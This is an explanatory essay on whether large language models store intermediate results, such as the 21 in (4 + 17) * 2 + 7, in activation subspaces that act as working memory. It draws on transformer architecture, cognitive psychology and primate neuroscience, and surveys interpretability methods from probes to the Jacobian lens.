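# Do activation subspaces in large language models serve as working memory for serial reasoning?

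## Where can a transformer keep an intermediate result?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a text piece by piece. Given (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =, a capable model can reply "49" at once, without writing out any steps. A person doing this calculation mentally would hold 21 in mind, then 42, and interpretability researchers, who study the insides of such networks, have asked whether models do something similar. One proposal is that a model keeps its unwritten intermediate results in activation subspaces, which are small, changing parts of its internal state. These subspaces would act as working memory, meaning temporary storage for a little information in a form that ongoing reasoning can use and replace. Much of the evidence comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models by Gurnee and colleagues.

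Nearly all current language models are transformers, and the design of a transformer leaves only a few places where the 21 could be.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, numerals or punctuation marks. The sum above becomes ten tokens, though the split varies between models: `(`, `4`, `+`, `17`, `)`, `*`, `2`, `+`, `7` and `=`. Each token occupies one position, and at each position the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

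At the start, this vector, called the embedding, encodes little more than which token is at that position. It then passes through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3, a model from 2020). Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each position separately. Each part uses the current vector to compute an update, then adds it to the vector. After the last layer, a fixed matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick the next token.

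The running total is the residual stream. After n layers, its value at one position is

h_n = e + w_1 + w_2 + … + w_n

where e is the embedding and w_i is whatever layer i added. The value of this vector at one layer and one position, for one input, is an activation.

Since layers only add to the residual stream, what layer 3 adds is still in the sum at layer 30 unless a layer in between adds its negative. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) reports hints of this in some MLP neurons, whose output weights point almost opposite to their input weights and so would cancel what the neurons pick up. There is some reason to expect this kind of clearing, because the residual stream has limited space. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber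 the dimensions by a hundred to one.

### Attention and the cache

Attention is the only part of a layer that moves information between positions. It computes a query, a key and a value vector from the residual stream at each position. It takes the dot product of the current position's query with the key at every position so far, and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the current position's residual stream. The queries and keys therefore determine which positions the information comes from, while the values determine what gets copied. Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel, each working in a small subspace, often of 64 or 128 dimensions.

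Information only travels forwards through the text, so the position of the equals sign can draw on the closing bracket but not the reverse. The keys and values at the bracket therefore stay the same however the text continues, and software saves them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them for each new token. If the model worked out 21 at the closing bracket, the keys and values of higher layers there could carry it, and later positions could read it but not change it.

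The one-way flow also limits how early the model can compute each number. No position before the 17 has access to both of the numbers that make 21. Similarly, the model can compute 42 no earlier than the position of the 2, and 49 no earlier than the position of the 7.

### Directions, subspaces and projection

How would a list of numbers hold a 21? The usual answer is geometrical, and three dimensions are enough to show it.

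For example, the activation h = (5, 0, 2) can be split into a part along the direction u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has length one, and a part at right angles to u. Multiplying h and u entry by entry and adding the results gives 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 + 2 × 0 = 3. The part along u is therefore 3u = (1.8, 2.4, 0), which is called the projection of h onto u. Subtracting it from h leaves the part at right angles, (3.2, −2.4, 2).

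A subspace is the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen directions. With u and a second direction v = (0, 0, 1), the subspace is a plane containing every vector of the form a·u + b·v. The projection of h onto that plane is (1.8, 2.4, 2). In a real model, a subspace might have ten dimensions out of several thousand.

One could also edit a stored item without changing the others. Subtracting 2u from h gives (3.8, −1.6, 2), which reduces the amount of u from 3 to 1 and leaves the amount of v at 2. If one direction stood for "the running total is 21" and another for "the text is a sum", a layer or an experimenter could change the first without changing the second.

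The linear representation hypothesis is that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the example of word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". According to the paper, one reason to expect this format is that neural networks consist mostly of linear operations, which handle directions well.

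A space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another, and a language model surely has to represent more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, the model uses directions that are only nearly at right angles, which allows many more of them but makes each one interfere slightly with the rest. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the networks represented only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, the networks represented more than two, with some interference between them.

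If the five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72 degrees apart, a feature of strength 1 also registers as 0.31 on each of its two neighbours and as −0.81 on the two directions further away. A readout that subtracts 0.31 and sets anything negative to zero removes these false readings and keeps 0.69 of the true one. But if two features with one neighbour between them are both on at strength 1, their sum points along that neighbour with strength 0.62. The same readout then reports only that neighbour, which was off, and misses the two features that were on. Superposition causes little interference as long as few features are active together, which matters for any memory that has to hold several results at once. It is very unclear, by the paper's own account, how far the toy results carry over to real language models.

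### Two axes, and a limit on the number of steps

Information in a transformer moves in two ways, up through the layers at one position (the depth axis) and from earlier positions to later ones through attention (the token axis). *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) represents this as a grid on which information moves "up" or "right".

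A longer prompt gives the model more positions to work at in parallel, but it doesn't let the model do more steps in sequence. Each layer's keys and values come from the residual stream as it enters that layer, so if the 21 first appears in layer 20 at the closing bracket, the equals sign can collect it in layer 21 at the earliest. Later positions can't use a result in an earlier layer than the one that produced it, so a chain of steps that each depend on the previous one must fit within the model's layers. If every step takes at least one layer, a 60-layer model can do at most 60 of them before it produces the next token, and probably far fewer, because a step such as an addition may take several layers.

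The model can get around the limit by writing a token, which is the only way a standard transformer can carry a result from a late layer back to an early one. If the model writes "4 + 17 = 21", the 21 enters the first layer as an embedding, and every layer is available for the next step. Reasoning written out like this before the answer is called a chain of thought.

The limit has moved little in recent years. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, Redwood Research, 2026) finds that serial depth in open-weight models closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly. It also reports a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that the computation in the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is at most twice as deep as in GPT-4. Designs that run the same layers repeatedly, or pass vectors instead of words from one step to the next,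 would break this pattern.

### Four possibilities for the 21

When a model answers the sum, then, the 21 could be in any of these places:

1. In the residual stream at the position where the model gives its answer, written by one layer and used by a later one.
2. In the cached keys and values of an earlier position, such as the closing bracket.
3. In the text, as a token the model has written.
4. Nowhere, because the model gets to 49 without it.

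More than one can hold at once, since a model might compute 21 at the bracket and copy it to the equals sign.

There is decent evidence that a transformer can store intermediate results across its layers. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) applied the final scoring matrix to the intermediate layers of LLaMA 3.2-3B to see which token would score highest if the model stopped at each layer. In 2,799 of 4,401 arithmetic prompts (63.6%), the intermediate result ranked first at some layer between 16 and 27. In the other prompts, the model may not have held the result, or may have held it in a form this readout misses. For the sum used here, Gurnee and colleagues report that 21, 42 and 49 become prominent in that order in successively later layers.

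Earlier positions are a harder case. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) removed as much as they could of the computation Llama-3-8B uses for sums of the form A + B + C. For nearly the first half of the layers, they replaced the activation at each position with an average over many prompts that had the same token there and different numbers elsewhere, so that no position held information about the others. They then let the last position attend to the others for just two layers before cutting it off again. The position of B never received information about A, so A + B could not have been stored there. The reduced model still gave the right answer on 99.5% of the prompts that the full model got right. This is strong evidence that the model can solve these sums without storing A + B at an earlier position, though the unmodified model may still store it there. The result is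 also less general than this figure suggests, because for A − B + C the same reduced model kept only 31% of the full model's correct answers, although Llama-3-8B is poor at those problems to begin with.

Shalev Merin's *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) reaches a similar view of arithmetic by a different method. Each problem had two equations, one of which needed the result of the other. Five tokens come between the equation for this sub-answer and the position that produces the final answer. Merin replaced all activations at those five tokens, in every layer, with those from a partner problem. If the tokens carried the sub-answer, the model should then have computed its final answer from the partner's sub-answer, but it gave that answer in only 0.2 to 0.3% of pairs. The same replacement at the token of one of the original numbers produced the predicted answer in 88 to 90%. (In 8% of pairs,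 the five-token swap did transfer the partner's final answer, so those tokens may hold a weak early trace of it.) Factual recall looks different. For "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", Merin finds that Qwen2.5-7B uses the unwritten country at an earlier position. The country is still readable at the last token, but replacing the whole state there changes nothing. Where a model keeps an intermediate result may therefore depend on the task.

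The last possibility on the list could take several forms. A model could multiply out the bracket and add 8, 34 and 7. It could get the final digit from the final digits of the inputs, estimate that the answer is about fifty, and settle on 49. Or it could have memorised the sum, since any function can in principle be stored as a table of inputs and outputs, although the table soon becomes impossibly large. Mamidanna and colleagues cite earlier work on sums with two numbers which suggests that models add by combining many rules of thumb, each good for a limited range of inputs, rather than by using a single procedure.

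None of this follows from calling the residual stream memory, as researchers have done from early on. Elhage and colleagues called the stream a communication channel in 2021 and compared its dimensions to "memory" or "bandwidth", and Gurnee and colleagues call it a "shared memory". Both descriptions fit the architecture, but they would fit a transformer with random weights that cannot add just as well. The forum post *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream* makes the same distinction, then tries to go further. It describes switching off components of a small model's activations one by one and tracing the effects through later layers, and it concludes that the stream looks like the working memory of a single pass. But the contents were running guesses about the next token, such as a closing bracket after "Copyright (C", and the output degraded badly when only the components in question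 were kept.

The question to settle is whether a trained model computing 49 stores the intermediate result 21 in an identifiable subspace of its activations and reads it from there for the next step, and whether it keeps using this kind of storage for 42 and later results.

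## What would count as working memory?

Psychologists disagree about what working memory is, and some of these disagreements affect what to look for in a language model. Alan Baddeley's *Working memory* (1992) defines it as a brain system for the "temporary storage and manipulation" of information that complex tasks such as reasoning require. He divides it into a phonological loop that stores and rehearses speech, a visuospatial sketch pad for images, and a central executive that controls attention. Shah and Miyake (2012), in *Models of Working Memory*, start from everyday multi-step tasks, such as working out a restaurant tip, in which people must briefly keep intermediate results in mind. The sum 21 is one such result in computing (4 + 17) * 2 + 7.

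Nelson Cowan counted nine definitions of working memory in the literature. In his reply to commentators in the Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM?* series, he favours a generic one: working memory is whatever holds information "temporarily in a heightened state of availability for use in ongoing information processing". Klaus Oberauer's contribution to the series, *#whatWM? e pluribus unum*, restricts the term to what the current task most needs. Cowan objects that if you met someone called Jan four seconds ago and suddenly need her name when a colleague walks in, this restriction seems to imply that the name was outside working memory until then.

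The same question comes up for models. Suppose someone asks only whether (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 is odd. It is odd whatever 4 + 17 equals, because doubling a whole number gives an even number and adding 7 makes it odd. If a model computed 21 anyway and kept it available, Cowan's definition of working memory would include it and Oberauer's probably wouldn't. The narrower definition is what matters for serial reasoning, because a result that no later step needs can't help produce the answer.

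### Storage and manipulation

Repeating a phone number takes storage, while saying it backwards also takes manipulation. Psychologists have separate tests for the two. The opening post of the Psychonomic Society's *#whatWM?* series (2016) describes simple-span tasks, in which people memorise a short list and recall it immediately, and complex-span tasks, in which they alternate between memorising and other work, such as checking whether 8 + 3 = 13.

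A transformer separates storage from processing fairly cleanly. The residual stream and the key-value cache hold vectors, and the attention heads and MLPs compute with them. A subspace can therefore be at most the store. Baddeley's full system would also include the layers that double the 21 and whatever determines which results are written to the store. To show that the store takes part in reasoning, one must show that those layers operate on its contents.

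### Memories that move

The brain can hold a memory until it is needed even as the pattern of activity that carries the memory changes. Neuroscientists call this dynamic coding.

In any shared storage, new input can overwrite what is already there. Libby and Buschman (2021) studied this problem in *Rotational Dynamics Reduce Interference Between Sensory and Memory Representations*. They found that neurons in a sensory region represented the current stimulus and the memory of a recent one along perpendicular directions. Some neurons kept their stimulus preferences over time, while others reversed them. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Brain Rotates Memories to Save Them From New Sensations* (2021), this mixture was enough to produce the whole rotation from the sensory direction to the memory direction.

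Two neurons are enough to see why. Count each neuron's activity relative to its average, and let sound A produce (1, 1) and sound B produce (−1, −1). When a sound ends, the second neuron reverses, so the memory of A is (1, −1). If B now follows A, the total activity is

(1, −1) + (−1, −1) = (0, −2).

The dot product of (0, −2) with (1, −1) is 2, the same value as for the memory of A alone. Its dot product with (1, 1) is −2, the value for hearing B, so both sounds can still be read. Without the reversal, the total would have been (1, 1) + (−1, −1) = (0, 0), and neither sound could be read from it.

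Human brain scans give some support to the idea. *Neural codes track prior events in a narrative* reports that while people followed an audiovisual story, some regions carried the preceding event in a code anticorrelated with the code for the current one. *Overcoming sensory-memory interference in artificial and biological neural networks* (2024) found that recurrent networks can arrive at something similar, using a combination of static and dynamic codes to protect memories from new input.

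A memory may also need to hold several items at once and keep them in order. Xie, Hu and colleagues, in *Geometry of sequence working memory in macaque prefrontal cortex* (2022), showed two monkeys sequences of two or three locations, drawn from six places on a ring. After a delay of 2.5 to 4 seconds, the monkeys had to look at the locations in the same order. Recordings from over 5,000 prefrontal neurons revealed a separate two-dimensional subspace for each rank in the sequence (first, second and third), with the subspaces nearly at right angles. For the sequence 5, 3, 1, the activity was roughly

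λ₁Q₁x(5) + λ₂Q₂x(3) + λ₃Q₃x(1)

where x(5) is the point for location 5 on a ring, Q₁ places that ring in the subspace for rank one, and λ₁ is the strength of the signal, which fell with rank. Decoders trained on sequences of two locations also worked on sequences of three. Neighbouring ranks overlapped more than distant ones, and when the monkeys got the order wrong, they mostly swapped neighbours. That is a correlation, although a suggestive one, and the geometry was less clear in the second monkey for sequences of three. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Oscillatory control over representational geometry of sequence working memory*, add that the timing of neurons' firing relative to a slow brain rhythm was tied to these subspaces, and that this relation broke down when the monkeys made errors.

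Xie and colleagues also found that the code changed over the course of the task. Their decoders worked throughout the delay but failed when applied to the periods when the monkeys saw or reproduced the sequence. So items can have separate subspaces even if those subspaces change over time. A model could likewise keep 21 and 42 in two subspaces, or overwrite 21 with 42 in one. Either would work for this sum, but in a long chain of steps, a model that used separate subspaces would run out of them sooner.

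A memory might even leave no trace in ongoing activity. In activity-silent storage, neurons stop signalling the item, and a temporary change in the connections between them preserves it until later input brings it back. *Bridging the Gap Between Believing and Memory Functions* describes short-term synaptic plasticity as one way to maintain information without ongoing activity. A standard language model's weights don't change while it answers, so the nearest equivalent is a result stored in the cache at an earlier position. The model may therefore have a record of 21 even if we can't find it in the activation at the equals sign.

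### Readers that move too

How can a memory be any use if its code keeps changing? It can if whatever reads it changes to match. Let c be the stored content, let Ec be its code at one layer, and let a component in that layer read it by applying a matrix R, which gives REc. If later layers rotate the code by Q, the same reader would get RQEc, which could be zero. But a later component that applies RQᵀ gets

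RQᵀQEc = REc

because the transpose Qᵀ undoes the rotation. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, and training adjusts them all together, so layer 30 can look for the 21 in a different direction from layer 20. It needs no signal that the code has moved.

However, layers only add to the residual stream, so information doesn't move by default. To rotate it, some layers must cancel the old code and write a new one in a different direction. An experimenter who checked only the new direction would see a similar result if the layers had copied the information there and left the original in place.

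The hypothesis also becomes too easy to satisfy if researchers can fit a new readout at every layer. They could then extract almost anything that follows from the input, since a flexible enough probe could find the 4 and the 17 and add them itself. Requiring the readout for 21 to also work when 21 came from 30 − 9 helps prevent this. But a probe alone can't establish what the model's own components read, which matters most.

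### Six criteria

For the running example, the definitions and the evidence from brains suggest these tests:

1. **The content is present.** A readout recovers 21 from the activations, including on problems outside the data used to fit it.
2. **The model uses it.** Replacing the code for 21 with the code for 31 changes the answer from 49 to 69.
3. **It outlasts the step that produced it.** The 21 remains usable after other computation has taken place.
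4. **New content can replace it.** Once the model has 42, the next step uses 42, and editing the old 21 no longer matters.
5. **Several operations can read it.** The model can double the same stored 21, compare it with 20 or report it.
6. **Capacity is limited.** Adding items eventually makes the stored ones less reliable.

The first two are the minimum for any claim about reasoning, but a single wire between two components could meet both. Persistence and replacement are what make something a memory. The capacity limit carries the least weight. Oberauer treats it as an empirical fact about people and leaves it out of his definition, and Cowan says his own definition doesn't necessarily include it either. Still, one would expect a limit wherever items share the same neurons. *Balancing Flexibility and Interference in Working Memory* (2021) attributes the human limit to interference between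 items in a distributed code, much like the interference that superposition causes in small artificial networks. (People manage about four chunks, by the estimate in *Expanded taxonomies of human memory*, while counts for Claude depend heavily on what one counts as an item.)

Presence can also be hard to establish, because a stored item can look like a planned response. *Minimally dependent activity subspaces for working memory and motor preparation* reports separate subspaces for the two in monkeys, but its reviewers objected that the design of the experiment made them very difficult to separate. In a language model, a direction that raises the score of the token "21" might hold the number for further use, or it might only reflect a tendency to output "21" next. If the model used the number in a step that produces a different token, that would be evidence of storage.

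*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) suggests testing persistence with a task based on trace conditioning, in which an animal has to link two stimuli across a gap in time. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic proposed a version for Claude. The model sees word sequences in which the first word determines the last, so that "violin" always leads to "river", with a varying number of distractors between them. The test involves deleting the J-space, which is the part of the activations that Gurnee and colleagues identify through its influence on what the model might say. Preliminary results indicate that the deletion impairs completion across longer gaps but not when the words are adjacent, as one would expect if the J-space bridges the gap. But a transformer, unlike an animal waiting through a silent interval, doesn't have to remember the first word, because "violin"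 is still in the cache. The model may need the J-space only to find the word again.

### Working memory and a global workspace

In the title of their paper, Gurnee and colleagues claim a global workspace, which is more than storage. A global workspace selects one piece of information and broadcasts it to many specialised processes, such as those for vision, language and movement. Any of these processes can then act on it, including the ones that produce speech, which is why people can report it. Dehaene and Naccache trace the idea to Bernard Baars. In the version they helped to develop, becoming conscious means entering the workspace. They also expect ignition, where the signal abruptly becomes sustained and widespread once the stimulus is strong enough.

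Working memory requires much less than broadcast. If the 21 were available only to the parts of a model that do arithmetic, it could still meet the criteria above, but it would hardly count as broadcast. Evidence of broadcast may also be weak evidence of storage. When experimenters replaced "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's J-space as the model read a Spanish passage, it named the wrong language, gave "Bonjour" for hello, and gave the franc as the old currency. Several processes evidently used the same content, but the result does not show that the content survived a delay or that the model could replace it as reasoning went on.

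Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point out that recurrent loops sustain activity in the brain's workspace, whereas a transformer makes a single forward pass for each token. They suggest that successive layers may stand in for time. Their support for the comparison deserves some caution because their own theory inspired the finding and, as they state at the outset, Anthropic invited their comments.

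### Rival accounts

A researcher who finds 21 in a model's activations must rule out at least four other explanations before concluding that it is held in a store. The table shows what each account predicts for four tests: reading the value, replacing 21 with 31, deleting it, and adding more work between the steps where the model produces and uses it.

| Account | Reading | Swapping | Deleting | Delaying |
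|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 21 is readable until its last use, perhaps in changing directions | The answer becomes 69, and other uses of 21 change too | The answer fails at any point before the last use | 21 survives unrelated work |
| Value passed once between layers | 21 is readable at the handover, and may linger | The answer becomes 69, but only before the one reader acts | The answer fails only before that reader acts | A later use requires computing 21 again |
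| Content fetched anew by attention | 21 appears at the current position when needed | An edit there works only after the fetch; an edit at the source works before it | Deletion there before the fetch does nothing; blocking the source does harm | Delay does little harm while the source is within reach |
| By-product that nothing reads | 21 is readable | The answer stays 49 | The answer stays 49 | 21 may persist or fade, with no effect |
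| Mode switch | The type of task is readable, but 21 is not | Swapping between two sums changes little | Accuracy shifts across many problems | The signal may last for the whole problem |

Deletion does little to distinguish these accounts, because the answer can fail under most of them, and it can also fail simply because the edit damaged the activation. A swap is more informative when it produces the specific wrong answer that the account predicts. The sum is a weak test because it needs 21 only once. A problem that required doubling 21 and then using 21 again would better distinguish a store from a value passed once.

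An intermediate answer could be active as a by-product, without the model using it to reach the final answer. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, give the example of a question asking for the first letter of a banana's colour. A model might retrieve "yellow" and take its first letter, or it might associate "y" directly with bananas, colours and letters. In the second case, "yellow" could still be active because bananas are yellow. They tested models on 6,547 two-step questions, mostly about celebrities' birthplaces. The scores of possible intermediate answers about two-thirds of the way up the models explained, on average, over half of the variance in the scores of final answers. Several candidates, such as yellow, brown and green, also seemed to be active together, with the matching letters in a similar order. Shalev and colleagues argue that this makes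 independent association less plausible, and the pattern also held for fictitious people, about whom the models could have known nothing. The argument is reasonable, but they didn't test causation directly, so a common cause remains possible. Their results also suggest that any working memory could hold a weighted set of possibilities rather than a single item.

A mode switch is a different kind of signal altogether, one that influences how a model approaches a problem without holding any of its intermediate results. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one in four families of small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They recorded the activation h at the last token of each question, just before the model answers, and took the difference between two averages:

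r = mean(h on reasoning questions) − mean(h on recall questions)

A typical reasoning question is "What is the answer of (5+2)*3?", while a typical recall question asks for the capital of the USA. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in a broad exam-style benchmark needed, and questions with higher ratings tended to have activations further along r (rank correlations of 0.84 for LLaMA3-8B and 0.75 for Mistral-7B).

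The authors then changed the activations during a run, adding a multiple of r for reasoning questions and subtracting a multiple of it for recall questions. Gemma2-9B's accuracy on the benchmark's reasoning questions rose from 29.2% to 44.7%, but Mistral-7B's rose only from 20.8% to 21.7%. On grade-school maths problems, the four models gained between 0.8 and 4.1 percentage points. The direction seems to influence how well these models reason, though the size of the effect varies considerably.

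The direction r is still a poor candidate for where a model stores the intermediate result 21. It is an average over many questions, which removes the intermediate results specific to each one and leaves what reasoning questions have in common. In Baddeley's terms, r is closer to the central executive than to either of the stores. Copying the component along r from (14 + 17) * 2 + 7 into the original sum should leave the answer at 49, because both problems need about the same amount of reasoning, whereas copying the contents of a real store at the right moment should change the answer to 69.

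## How are candidate subspaces found?

To replace the code for 21 with the code for 31, researchers first have to find which directions in the activation carry the code, because the architecture doesn't label them. The methods for finding these directions differ mainly in what the researcher has to specify beforehand: the value to look for, a whole algorithm, or nothing beyond the model and some text.

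### Probes and principal components

The simplest method is a difference of means, which Hong and colleagues used to find the direction that separates reasoning questions from recall questions. To find the code for 21, a researcher could compare the average activations for sums in which the bracket comes to 21 with those for sums in which it comes to 31. But the resulting direction includes everything that differs between the two sets on average. If the sums in the first set always start with 4 and those in the second with 14, the direction will partly encode the first number instead of the total.

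Gurnee and colleagues reduced this problem when they looked for unwritten intermediates in factual questions. For each intermediate, such as China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied it through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. The equivalent for 21 would be to average over prompts containing 4 + 17, 30 − 9 and 3 * 7, followed by different operations.

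A linear probe takes the same kind of labelled activations, but learns weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is high when the total is 21 and low when it isn't. Training lets the probe use one part of the activation to cancel noise in another, so the best direction for reading a value can be a bad one for changing it. Suppose the activation is (s + n, n), where s is 1 for a total of 21 and 0 for 31, and n is unrelated noise. The difference of means is (1, 0), and reading along it gives s + n. A trained probe can find (1, −1), which gives (s + n) − n = s. But moving the activation along (1, −1) would also change the second coordinate, which has nothing to do with the total.

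Linear probes also overfit easily. In a space of d dimensions, a probe can perfectly separate d + 1 typical points however they are labeled, so with 4,096 dimensions it could fit random labels to about four thousand activations. Researchers guard against this by testing the probe on new problems and comparing it with one trained on shuffled labels. Passing these tests doesn't show that the model uses the information. Gurnee and colleagues also note that each probe covers only the one concept its designer thought of.

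Principal component analysis (PCA) shows how a whole range of values is arranged. Its input is a set of activations in which one factor varies. For the running total, one could average the activations over many problems for each total from 10 to 40, so that other differences mostly cancel. PCA then finds the direction along which these 31 averages vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary next most, and so on. The first few directions span the candidate subspace. If the model represented the last digit of the total as a point on a circle, like the rings of locations in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex, PCA could reveal the circle in two dimensions. A probe for 21 alone would give a single direction and miss the circle.

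PCA ranks directions by variance, but a direction's variance may have little to do with whether the model uses it. If the activations are (10x, y), where x and y vary equally, the first component lies along x even if the next layer uses only y. This matters in real transformers because a few of their activation values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*). Averaging over problems removes some of this unwanted variation, but not the part that varies with the total.

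### Searching with a hypothesised algorithm

Distributed alignment search (DAS) makes the effect of an edit part of the search. It starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm, for example that the model computes a running total T from the bracket, doubles it and adds 7. It also needs pairs of prompts, such as these:

- base: (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, where T is 21 and the answer is 49
- source: (14 + 17) * 3 + 1, where T is 31 and the answer is 94

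If T alone moved from the source to the base, the algorithm would give 31 × 2 + 7 = 69, which is not the answer to either prompt.

DAS looks for a part of the activation that behaves like T. It learns a rotation, meaning a new set of axes at right angles to one another, and copies the first k coordinates on those axes from the source activation into the base activation. If P is the projection onto those k axes, the edited activation is

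h′ = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

The model then finishes its run from h′. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the model's weights, to make 69 the most likely answer here and the corresponding answer most likely for many other pairs. This produces a k-dimensional subspace and a score for how often the swap works on new pairs. Unlike a probe, DAS does not require assuming that the easiest direction to read is the one that affects the answer.

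However, the search tests only the algorithm the researcher had in mind. If the model multiplies out the bracket and never computes T, the search should fail without revealing what the model does instead. The search can also find a subspace that the model doesn't use. Suppose the activation is (x, y), where x tracks T but doesn't affect the answer, while y affects the answer but is always 0 in normal runs. If x is 0 in the base and 2 in the source, swapping the component along the diagonal between the two axes adds (1, 1) to the base. This sets y to 1 and changes the answer. The diagonal would then look like where the model keeps T, although the model doesn't use it in normal runs.

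### Learning a dictionary of features

With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the researcher doesn't have to choose a value or an algorithm at all. The input is a very large number of activations from ordinary text. A separate small network learns to approximate each of them as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where b is a constant vector, the dᵢ are learned directions, and the fᵢ are strengths that can't be negative. Training penalises errors in the approximation and also penalises the strengths, so most of them end up at zero for any given activation. The idea comes from superposition, and the network computes each strength with the same kind of thresholded readout as in the example with five features and two dimensions.

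Training an SAE produces a dictionary of thousands or even millions of features. People or other models then have to interpret each one, usually from the texts that activate it most. Gurnee and colleagues list this extra step and the cost of training as the main drawbacks. SAEs have two more drawbacks for finding intermediate results. An SAE learns to reconstruct activations, so it can neglect a component that is small but has a large effect on the answer. And a standard SAE covers one layer, so tracking the 21 through later layers means matching features between separately trained dictionaries.

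### Reading an activation as words

Lenses avoid the labelling by translating an activation into the model's own vocabulary. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist described the first one, the logit lens, in 2020. It applies the model's final scoring matrix to an intermediate layer, as in the arithmetic experiment on LLaMA 3.2-3B. This takes almost no computation, but it assumes a direction means the same thing in the middle of the model as at the end. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could answer with "red" only by first identifying Mars. The logit lens showed both "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below about 58% of the model's depth it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

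The tuned lens corrects for the change of format by learning, for each layer, a matrix and a constant vector that turn the activation into a prediction of the model's final output. Its weakness is that it is trained to match that output. If an early activation reveals that the answer will be a colour, the lens scores best by guessing the most likely colour, and it would lose accuracy by reporting Mars. On this question, the tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the depth onwards. Gurnee and colleagues also found that in the early layers, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant vector, which is the same for every input. Its predictions there were common outputs that depended little on the activation.

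### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which also has one matrix per layer. They obtained each matrix by measuring how changes in an activation affect later computation, instead of training it to predict the output.

If someone adds a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t, the final-layer activation at position t′ changes by approximately Jδ. J is the Jacobian, a table of partial derivatives whose entry in row i and column j gives the change in coordinate i of the final activation per unit of change in coordinate j of the earlier one. The J-lens uses an average of many such tables:

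J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

The average runs over source positions t, over target positions t′ (the same position and all later ones), and over a thousand text sequences of 128 tokens each. The readout for an activation h is then

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

where W_U is the final scoring matrix, norm is the rescaling the model normally applies before it, and softmax turns scores into probabilities.

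A two-dimensional example shows how this differs from the logit lens. Suppose W_U reads "21" from the direction (1, 0), but layer 20 encodes 21 along (0, 1), and later layers convert (0, 1) into (1, 0). For the layer-20 activation (0, 3), the logit lens gives "21" a score of 0. The Jacobian J_ℓ maps this activation to (3, 0), so the J-lens gives "21" a score of 3. If J_ℓ were the identity matrix, the two lenses would be the same.

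The J-lens also gives each token w a direction at each layer, v_w = J_ℓᵀu_w, where u_w is the row of W_U for that token. Apart from the rescaling, the score for "21" is the dot product of v_21 with the activation. A J-lens direction can therefore be used as a probe without any labelled examples of sums.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompt with known intermediates, including two-step questions, arithmetic and rhymes. The J-lens did best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on the two-step questions. The tuned lens found almost nothing on two of the six, where the next token was just a full stop or a line break, so predicting it revealed nothing about the intermediate. The comparison favours the J-lens in one respect, because all the intermediates were single tokens.

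The lens also takes fairly little data to make. Gurnee and colleagues report that averaging over as few as ten prompts was enough to beat the other two lenses. *U-Space* (2026) uses the same kind of average and describes it as specific to one version of a model but independent of the task. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) nevertheless applies a lens made for the base version of Olmo-3-7b to three later versions without refitting it.

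### What the averaging selects

Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts is meant to separate what an activation could lead the model to say from what it leads the model to say in one context. In the sum, strengthening the code for 21 might mainly raise the score of "49", because later layers double the total and add 7. The Jacobian for that prompt alone would associate the code with "49". But suppose, with invented numbers, that strengthening the code raises the score of "49" by 1 in only one prompt out of a thousand and raises the score of "21" by 0.1 in all of them. The average effect is then 0.001 on "49" and 0.1 on "21", so the averaged lens labels the direction "21".

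Averaging also discards things. Ostrow and colleagues show that the size of the averaged effect of a direction v (of length one) is a product of three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

Here, a is the average size of the effect in individual cases. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. Of these, ρ_τ measures how much of the effect remains after averaging over later positions, and ρ_c measures how much remains after averaging over contexts. If a direction raises a score by 1 at the next token and lowers it by 1 at the token after that, its average effect is zero, however strongly the model relies on it.

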